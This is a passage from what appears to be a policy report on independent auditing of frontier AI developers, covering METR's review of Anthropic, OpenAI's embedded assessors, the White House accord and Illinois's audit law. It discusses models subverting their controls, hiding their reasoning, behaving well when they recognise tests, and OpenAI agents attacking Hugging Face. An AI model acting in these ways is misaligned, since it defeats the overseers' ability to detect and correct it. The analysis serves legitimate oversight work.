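METR saw all the evidence it relied on, so redaction does not make its conclusion less likely to be right, but it does leave readers with less evidence for judging that conclusion. Suppose a reader initially thinks a doubling is as likely as not, and that METR would report one 90% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. After reading METR's conclusion, the reader should put the probability of a doubling at about 82%. Another reader, who otherwise agrees, fears that Anthropic could have selected the data it showed METR so that METR would report a doubling 60% of the time even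 if there were none. That reader should put the probability at only 60%. The two could settle much of their disagreement by examining the evidence if it were public, but without it they can only argue about how far to trust METR and Anthropic.

Readers can't easily correct for Anthropic's interests either. A company about to sell shares may want investors to hear that its research is speeding up, but the same news makes regulation more likely. People could also honestly disagree about what the evidence meant. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too.

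Still, there are serious reasons to redact. METR's findings are alarming because they suggest that AI is speeding up the development of more powerful AI. If the evidence included the methods that made this possible, publishing it would help every other developer do the same, including less careful ones. Companies might also respond to a demand for full publication by showing reviewers less, and the public would then get neither the evidence nor the conclusion. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report. Reviewers can also be a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

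These arguments support keeping the evidence from rivals and the public, but they are weaker against showing it to someone who can be bound to secrecy. A committee of the British Parliament has asked for this kind of access. In a letter to the committee, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the unredacted report. She conceded that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day, December 4, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that reasons for not publishing material do not justify withholding it from a committee whose job is scrutiny. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

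Byrne's argument is stronger, though a parliamentary committee may not be the best recipient, since few of its members could interpret data on how a company trains its models. Brundage and colleagues expect the public to get a summary or redacted version of an audit, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, get the full version. A second evaluator could also read the full report and state whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Redactions could have an end date. Training methods that would help a competitor in November 2026 will probably be common knowledge a few years later, and a company that expects its evidence to become public eventually has a reason not to redact material that is merely embarrassing.

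It would also help if reviewers routinely judged the redactions. METR (2026) discussed them in its March review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Two months later, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that the February Risk Report relied substantially on non-public evidence, but METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. METR's powers here come from its agreements with Anthropic, not from a statute such as Illinois's audit law, so they can change from one review to the next.

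Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's own staff, has doubts about relying on conclusions without evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity some weeks before the assessment came out, Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments. Accountants can report a conclusion without the evidence because they share settled methods, and readers know roughly what those methods involve. There are no such methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and companies do not make standardised claims about it that an auditor could confirm or refute. If Cotra is right, redaction does more harm in this field than in finance, because other researchers need the evidence to work out what a good assessment would look like.

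### Where the November assessment falls

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research involved far more access than AAL-1. METR saw internal data on training and computing power, examined unreleased models' scores and questioned staff. It also did not simply accept Anthropic's claims, as its criticism of the August report shows. In both respects, the assessment resembles AAL-2.

The assessment's scope was much narrower than that of AAL-2, which requires a view of risks across the company. METR looked closely at one risk. In this assessment, it did not examine whether Anthropic's model weights were secure against theft, how well the company's safeguards prevented misuse, or who could overrule its safety staff. METR had covered some of these subjects in other reviews, but under different terms and at different times, and nobody has combined the results into one conclusion about the company.

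METR also depended on Anthropic for nearly all its data. Interviews and document comparisons can reveal inconsistencies, but they might not reveal a dataset that Anthropic had left out. This reliance keeps the assessment far from AAL-4, and it would be a weakness even at AAL-2 if METR could not draw figures directly from Anthropic's systems.

METR's November report is best described as an AAL-1 assessment with AAL-2 access. The October review of the misalignment section was weaker, AAL-1 at best, because METR had only a document that Anthropic had written. Redaction does not lower either grade, because the levels describe how much confidence an auditor's work can support, not how much of that work the auditor can publish. Readers of the November report should therefore consider both what METR was able to find out and how much of it Anthropic allowed METR to show.

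The assessment also differs from an audit in the stricter sense. METR estimated the pace of Anthropic's research and gave a range, whereas an auditor would judge whether a stated criterion was met. METR came closer to this when it compared the July models with the early-warning threshold, but it could say only that a crossing was "plausible", which is not a finding for or against the company.

METR's six embedded employees could close some of the gap to AAL-2. With access like an employee's, they could take figures directly from Anthropic's systems and follow a question from research into security or governance. They would also be present when the company made decisions, instead of reading about them months later. But METR needs Anthropic's permission to stay, as it does at OpenAI, where it has tested the monitoring of internal agents. METR can risk losing that permission more easily than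 most evaluators can, because it takes no fees and raised about $71 million in donor commitments in the six months to August 2026. A smaller evaluator that depended on access to one company for most of its work would find it harder to write that the company's public report had understated the truth.

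## The 2026 White House accord and OpenAI's embedded assessors

METR could study Anthropic's research only because Anthropic agreed to it. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised the White House that they would have outsiders check their safety controls. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the 2026 accord.

In the accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the companies agreed to adopt controls that monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking, bring in outside assessors, and have an independent board committee review reports on the controls. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but that the government announced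 no way of enforcing it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the FTC, whose investigation of AI companies became public the same week.

The accord sets no penalty for breaking it, but a company that falsely claims to have kept it could still face legal action. If a company tells customers that independent auditors have checked its safety controls, the FTC can ask for the evidence, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements may apply too.

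### The December deadlines

The September text set no dates. In early December, after the six companies met the administration's AI task force, the White House published five commitments with deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them and notes that they remain voluntary. (The December list has SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in xAI's place.)

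| Deadline | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who counts as an auditor, what criteria apply, and when the work must finish |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Which controls, and how long the timeline may be |
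| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How demanding the minimum is |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether the meeting has to happen |

On January 1, anyone will be able to see whether a company has published a roadmap and named an auditor. But hiring an auditor takes only a signed contract, so a company that paid a consultant on December 30 to spend two days reading its policies could say it had met the deadline.

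The order of the dates also creates problems. A company can hire its auditor a month before it has any internal standards, so neither may know yet what the audit will test. Hiring early does let the auditor object to weak standards before the company adopts them. But the board committee may meet in January before any auditor has finished, and it would then have to rely on what managers tell it to review compliance.

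OpenAI may already have met the deadline for hiring an auditor. In November it brought in four outside organisations to examine parts of its safety work. OpenAI claims that this satisfies the accord, and Mowshowitz (2026) finds the claim plausible in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. None of the four is examining OpenAI's controls as a whole. If they count as auditors, another company could satisfy the accord with a single narrow test.

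### Who counts as independent

The most direct criticism of the accord came from the head of Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord requires independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai suggests accreditation, where appropriate, as one way to show that an assessor is competent and impartial. Accreditation rules would probably send work to Schellman and exclude some of its competitors.

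The criticism is nonetheless sound, and the December deadlines did not resolve it. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's controls and then issues a favourable report on them. The published accord does not rule this out, and the deadlines make it more likely, because a company that has to write standards in January will be tempted to ask the auditor it hired in December for help.

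Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review. The article also warns that smaller developers may not be able to afford an expensive process. Illinois has gone further than the accord by writing an audit requirement into law.

### What Altman promised

An attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face led to much of this activity. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that ordinary outside tests on a finished model could not have caught the attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An evaluator needs to see what goes on inside the company to catch something like that.

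*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for embedded assessments, in which evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

METR's March 2026 test of Anthropic's monitoring was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Charnock and colleagues, the assessors could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had far more records than they could read, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

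In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman then promised on September 12 that independent evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access".

Employees vary widely in what they can see, so the promise needs a definition before anyone can check it. Charnock and colleagues offer a usable definition, under which evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. If evaluators ask for more, the company should provide it or give them a specific reason for refusing.

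An auditor could test whether an outside assessor has employee-like access. Suppose, with invented figures, that an OpenAI researcher who looks for model misbehaviour during training can open 40 internal systems, and an assessor with the same task can open 12. The auditor would list the other 28 and ask for OpenAI's written reason for withholding each one. Some reasons will be good, since payroll records, for example, have nothing to do with misbehaving models. If OpenAI has no written reason for most of the 28, the assessor does not have employee-like access.

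### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's assessors on November 16. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it says they would get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which is less access than Altman promised.

| Assessor | What it examines | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | The public, in two reports |
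| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), with a test of its monitoring planned later | The public, after redaction |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | The public, for released models only; a board committee gets everything |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Training runs, to help find and fix problems | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

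Apollo Research has the largest team whose size is public. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December.

METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the training run that OpenAI selected, using OpenAI's monitoring records and saved copies of the model from different stages of training. But a problem in a smaller run would be outside METR's scope.

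Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff, each of whom OpenAI must approve, work on site with equipment OpenAI provides. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that exists only inside the company, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI decides whether to grant any requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI while it writes its first report, because the two plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 and have not settled the details.

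Goodfire is the hardest of the four to describe as an auditor. Its main readers are the people whose work it examines, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders won't learn much from it about whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

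### How close this comes to employee-like access

The recommendations from Charnock and colleagues make a fair yardstick because they appeared before OpenAI announced its terms.

| | Recommended | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and documents | The same as comparable employees | A selection, which varies by assessor |
| Staff | The same as comparable employees | For Apollo, people OpenAI has approved in advance |
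| Duration | Continuous | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Public reports | Detailed, at least every quarter | Two from Apollo, one from Transluce |
| Redaction | Only for sensitive information; the evaluator says whether it matters to the conclusions | Much the same for Apollo; a wider right over non-public information for Transluce |
| Serious disagreements | To the board or another oversight body | For Transluce, to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee |

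OpenAI does well on the last two rows and badly on the first three. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee, and Transluce has no reason to understate the access it negotiated.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak was not a neutral source, since OpenAI had fired him the month before, but his description of the gap matches Transluce's.

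OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said they get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

Giving assessors access to Slack requires particular care. In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), Apollo Research distinguishes between secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, and secrets that fit in a few sentences, such as a detail of an algorithm. A company can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much anyone can copy, but these measures don't stop a person from remembering a short secret. Slack is full of short secrets, and an assessor who reads it will come across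 many that have nothing to do with safety.

That argument supports supervised access more than a complete ban. An assessor who has signed a confidentiality agreement and accepted a cooling-off period before joining a competitor could sit in a secure room and read the channels where staff discuss monitoring failures. OpenAI's protocols already cover an on-site environment and cooling-off periods.

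Altman has therefore not yet fulfilled his promise, but he has not broken it either. OpenAI calls the program a first phase and may widen it. Mowshowitz is less hopeful because OpenAI linked the program to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's promise. If the accord becomes the standard, OpenAI has probably done enough to meet it, and Altman's more demanding promise can lapse without anyone withdrawing it. An auditor would ask Altman for a date by which assessors will have the access he described.

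### Testing a claim

Much of Apollo Research's work follows a method it published in September 2026 in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*. Evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report publicly on the result. This gives them a definite question to answer, which an assessor given only general access would lack.

The developer begins by stating a safety claim. OpenAI defines this as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also expects the developer to state the risks and circumstances the claim covers, the assumptions behind it and how far anyone can rely on it. Several claims together make up a safety case.

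A developer could choose only claims that are easy to support. To guard against this, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that any developer must be able to make to continue safely. The claims concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors. OpenAI's pilot uses almost the same four.

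| Claim in the pilot | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion. | A training task that rewarded the model for getting around its controls |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion. | A test in which the model attempts it |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use. | A single real attempt |
| OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion. | A model that undermines its controls while its written reasoning looks innocent |

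OpenAI then provides evidence. For the first stage, it has promised to supply Apollo with selected models and training data, test results, behaviour its monitors have flagged, and records of how it intervened during training.

The intervention records matter because a reviewer who tests only the finished model would not know how the developer had intervened during training. Suppose OpenAI notices alarming reasoning in a half-trained model and adds training examples of more acceptable reasoning. The alarming passages disappear, but the tendency behind them might remain. Apollo Research points out that a developer who does this often enough is in effect training the model to hide its reasoning, even if each intervention was sensible. It proposes that developers log what they saw each time and what they did about it.

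The evaluator then looks for a counterexample to the claim about internal use. One is enough to refute the claim, but failing to find one proves much less. If models attempted subversion in one of every 100,000 sessions, an evaluator who read 10,000 randomly chosen sessions would have less than a 10% chance of seeing an attempt. A 95% chance would take about 300,000 sessions. Apollo will have to search for suspicious sessions, and its search will work only if the models' reasoning reveals the attempts. Finding no counterexample to the third claim is therefore weak evidence for it unless the fourth claim holds.

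Apollo and OpenAI word the second claim differently. Apollo's version is that strong tests suggest the model has no propensity for subversion, while OpenAI's is that the tests fail to bring it out. A model that recognised the tests and behaved well could satisfy OpenAI's version and still have the propensity, so Apollo should state in its report which version it tested.

Finally, the evaluator publishes a conclusion on whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or leaves it unresolved. The evaluator should also report what it could not examine. Apollo's two reports will include the questions Apollo could not assess.

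This method is close to an audit, with the developer's claim as the criterion. It suits a claim about a model, such as "this model did not attempt subversion", better than a promise about conduct, such as "we will test every model before release". But the same steps would work for a promise if the company first claimed to have kept it over some period. OpenAI's principles include one question of this kind, whether its staff followed the conditions of a safety case.

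### Reporting on the limits of access

In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. The November terms are better. According to Apollo's summary, which Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

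Apollo calls its right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency". Transluce has a similar right and plans to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It will document the conditions of its work using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A similar record of requests and refusals would have helped in checking OpenAI's computing pledge.

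Transluce can examine a model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about it. These may be the models the public most needs to hear about, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in internal testing. The Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's full findings, including whatever OpenAI redacts from the public version. This is a safeguard if the committee has the staff and the will to act on the findings, but critics found no public evidence that it had dedicated staff.

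Apollo cannot publish information from its conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs. If the logs for that weekend are missing too, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. OpenAI has a fair reason for this rule, since engineers can be mistaken and Apollo might report a rumour as fact. But the rule makes the finding rest on management's assertion instead of the engineer's account. Facebook's 2020 order, by contrast, barred its assessor from relying primarily on management's word.

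Asking for the attestation also reveals to OpenAI that someone has shared information. With a short list of approved employees, managers might easily guess who it was. An employee who isn't on the list can't approach Apollo privately because, according to NPR, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI's staff had recent reasons to be cautious. News emerged on October 1 that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had violated its rules for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

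In an open letter on October 8, the three fired researchers denied mishandling anything. They wrote that the company's statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" and afraid to work in ways that had until then been normal at OpenAI. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that they warned of a "chilling" effect. OpenAI responded the next day that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

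According to Forlini's (2026) *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been the technical contact for the two outside evaluators who examined it, so talking to outsiders about sensitive matters was part of his job. The two sides presumably disagree about where that job ended and a breach began.

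Outsiders cannot settle this from the public statements. The useful evidence would be the confidentiality rules in force at the time, the agreement with the outside organisation, the messages in question, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar material. OpenAI says it investigated, so it should have most of this. An independent reviewer could read it and report whether the rules clearly prohibited what the three did, without publishing the confidential information.

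Even if OpenAI had good grounds, other employees who are unsure what is allowed will tend to avoid anything that might not be. That would hamper an assessor, because employees often know about a problem before it appears in any report. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised cybersecurity concerns months before the Hugging Face attack and that the company ignored them.

OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing the rules on what employees may tell an embedded assessor and promising not to punish anyone who follows them. It could also let assessors choose whom to interview, speak with them privately, and ask for attestations without revealing which conversation prompted them. Without these protections, if Apollo hears nothing troubling from employees in four months, it will be hard to tell whether they had no concerns or were afraid to raise them.

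## Illinois's audit law and the question of who may audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, now Public Act 104-0538) will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year starting January 1, 2028, whether or not they have promised to. Illinois is the first US state to require such audits, according to the law firm Cooley. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish safety frameworks, but not to have their compliance audited.

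The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later. The audit duty applies to companies above the same thresholds as SB 53's main duties, which are 10^26 computing operations and $500 million in annual revenue. The computing total includes later fine-tuning, and the revenue total includes affiliates' revenue. A company that passes these thresholds after 2027 has 90 days before the duty applies.

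### What the audit covers

The auditor examines whether the developer complied with Section 10, which contains most of the Act's safety duties. Section 10 requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it may redact what it publishes only where necessary, for example to protect trade secrets.

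The auditor should therefore compare the company's public statements about catastrophic risk with its internal documents, as METR did with Anthropic's August Risk Report, and judge whether the company's redactions were necessary. But the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor could find full compliance with Section 10 at a company that had reported an incident late.

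The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that hires model evaluators could qualify. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the results. A developer can still replace a critical auditor the following year. It may also be able to buy other services from an auditor that reports favorably, because the Act does not define "financial interest".

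The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the Act. The auditor's report must contain seven things:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for complying better
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior staff to carry out these duties and given them enough power
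- a list of the people who worked on the audit
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have
- the audit's method and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted copy and a short summary of the findings on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. If either office asks for access to the report, the developer can still redact it. Another section exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to obtain one sometimes.

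The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a developer that hires its first auditor late in 2028 might publish nothing until well into 2029.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalties apply to a developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own framework. For any company the Act covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so a published finding of noncompliance may concern the company more than the fine. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits.

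### "Substantially complied"

Neither the Act nor auditing standards define substantial compliance. The standards cover how to plan an audit, gather evidence and document the work. Financial auditors judge their evidence against detailed accounting rules, but nobody has written equivalent rules for managing catastrophic risks from AI.

Two hypothetical developers each have a framework with 40 commitments. The first breaks one by releasing its most dangerous model without the promised safeguards against biological weapons. The second breaks six by finishing routine paperwork a few days late. By a simple count, the first has complied with 97.5% of its commitments and the second with 85%, although the first developer's failure is far worse. One auditor might excuse both companies, and another might excuse only the second.

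The EU's platform audits have the opposite problem, since a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. An Illinois auditor could do better by agreeing on a list of critical commitments with the developer before looking at any evidence. Failing any of these would rule out substantial compliance, while lesser failures would count only if there were many. The auditor could publish the list as part of the audit's method and report the result for each commitment, so readers could disagree with the overall verdict.

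Each auditor would still draw up a different list, so readers couldn't safely compare two companies' results. A shared standard may take years. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that experts agree little about the key risks and that it is notoriously difficult to build tests that measure what they are meant to.

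The Act also does not require auditors to report what they could not examine. They may still do so, and should, because "we found no material deviations" means little if the developer withheld half the test results.

### Notes and copies

The developer must show the auditor the relevant material, but it can restrict note-taking and copying, stop the auditor from keeping or removing anything, and require that the work take place on its premises. It can impose these limits to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, which together cover most of what an auditor would want to write down.

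Suppose an auditor reads 59 monitoring alerts in a locked room at the developer's office and finds that staff mishandled one, but can't record which one. If the developer disputed the finding, the auditor would have only memory to rely on. Next year's auditor couldn't check whether the developer had fixed the problem, and the attorney general would have trouble using the finding in court.

A total ban on notes would probably conflict with the Act, because accepted auditing standards require working papers, the auditor's own notes of what they examined and concluded. An audit could still work under lesser restrictions. For example, the auditor could write full notes on a computer that never leaves the building, and take away only a numbered list of the documents examined, with a digital fingerprint of each. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters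 the file, so the auditor could later show whether a document was the one they had read.

Under this arrangement, the developer holds the auditor's notes. The contract would have to specify who can open them and how long the developer must keep them. The auditor should settle these terms before starting work, while it can still turn the job down.

### The evidence behind the report

The developer must keep the unredacted audit report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". The Act does not specify which model, so a developer that always has at least one deployed might have to keep every report indefinitely. The developer must also keep for five years any information it redacts from a published document.

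Neither rule covers the evidence behind the report, such as test results, monitoring logs, and records of who approved a release and why, unless the developer redacted that material from something it published. Nothing else in the Act requires the developer to keep this evidence, so under the Act it could delete its logs after the auditor left, and nobody could then check whether the report was right. Other laws might forbid the deletion, for instance during a lawsuit.

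The Act exempts the auditor's working papers from public-records requests if they reach the state, but it does not require the auditor to keep any. Auditing standards may require this, but they bind only the auditor, and the developer may have stopped the auditor from copying the evidence. The FTC's 2020 order against Facebook avoided this problem by requiring the assessor to keep the relevant documents for the agency. Illinois could add a similar rule and also require the developer to preserve whatever the auditor relied on for as long as the developer keeps the audit report.

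### Promises the company wrote itself

A developer must comply with its own framework, so the auditor has to check commitments that the company wrote itself. If a framework requires 30 days of expert testing before each release, and the company releases a model on day 27, the auditor should report a deviation and the attorney general could seek a penalty. If the framework requires only "testing appropriate to the risk", the same release probably complies, so companies have a reason to word their commitments vaguely.

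The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased model weights and manages models it uses internally. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and can do so in general terms. OpenAI and Anthropic have each already written a separate, less demanding document for SB 53.

Some things discourage vague commitments. A developer that deletes a precise promise must publish the new framework and justify the change within 30 days, where critics would see it. Precision can also protect a company. A clearer clause would have spared OpenAI the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The auditor's most useful tool is the assessment of internal controls. If a commitment is so vague that the company has no specific steps for carrying it out, the auditor can report that there was nothing to test.

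The audit mostly does not cover promises a company makes outside its framework. The auditor would have no reason to check whether OpenAI gave safety research the chips it promised in 2023, or whether its assessors have "employee-like access", unless the company had put those promises in its framework or made misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### Registering and licensing auditors

Illinois makes the developer responsible for finding a competent auditor, and does not require the auditor to have a licence or state approval. Other legislatures have begun to address who may audit.

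| Bill | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 9, 2026 | Requires AI auditors to register from January 1, 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 9, 2026 | Has the state designate expert auditors, under criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Signed April 8, 2026 | Orders a study of whether to create a framework for such auditors |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 23, 2026; not enacted | Would require annual audits and license some auditors |

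CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the text of California's registration law. From 2029, anyone must register before selling or conducting an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. To register, an auditor must describe its services and methods and pay a fee, but the law requires no examination or minimum experience. The state must tell the public that registration is not an endorsement.

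The rules for registered auditors are stricter than those in Illinois. Registered auditors cannot audit a system or control that they helped to design. Schellman's chief executive complained that the White House accord allows this conflict. They must also report material gaps in the evidence or access they had, and keep for ten years the documents needed to support their results. Licensed accountants can meet the independence and reporting rules largely by following their profession's standards.

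Legislators weakened one rule before passing the law. An earlier version barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could apply to the company the day after signing a favourable report.

It is unclear whether California's AB 1405 will apply to an audit that Illinois law requires but that takes place in San Francisco. The same internal controls would help a developer comply with both states' laws, which suggests that the auditor must register in California. But AB 1405 does not affect audits required by other statutes that become operative before its own effective dates, and the Illinois requirement starts a year before California's registration requirement. If the California rules apply, the auditor would have to keep evidence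 for ten years and so could not accept a developer's ban on copying it.

SB 813 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) creates a higher status, called "independent verification organization", for auditors that show expertise in assessing AI risks. These organizations can charge market rates, but not fees that depend on the result. No developer has to hire one, and a press release from the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

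Early versions of the bill gave developers a much stronger reason to take part than the final law does. In the first, certification was a defence against lawsuits over harm caused by a model. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and the final law treats an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Legal protection would have brought auditors more customers, but it would also have rewarded developers for finding the most lenient auditor.

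Legislators also dropped a plan for a state commission that would have written the missing standards. In its analysis of the earlier bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for companies that did substantially more. The final law requires a state agency to set criteria for choosing auditors and to consult working groups on standards, which is a slower way to reach a common definition of compliance.

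Virginia's original HB 797 would have required verifiers to get a licence from the state's technology agency and included an advisory board on AI safety, according to Cardinal News (2026). The enacted version, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), only directs a legislative commission to study the idea, consider licensing if it recommends going ahead, and report by November 1, 2026.

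### A standards body on the model of FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation, funded by the industry, that oversees US brokerage firms. As the Cato Institute explains, bodies of this kind write rules, inspect firms and can expel members, while the SEC supervises them and reviews their rules. An article in Lawfare proposed a similar body for AI in April 2026, and Google adopted the idea in June. In July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for such a body and said he wanted it running before the end of the year.

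*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that under Hassabis's plan, a board of independent technical experts would review AI models, and the body would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version under SEC supervision, which the White House was reviewing. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body among themselves by mid-September.

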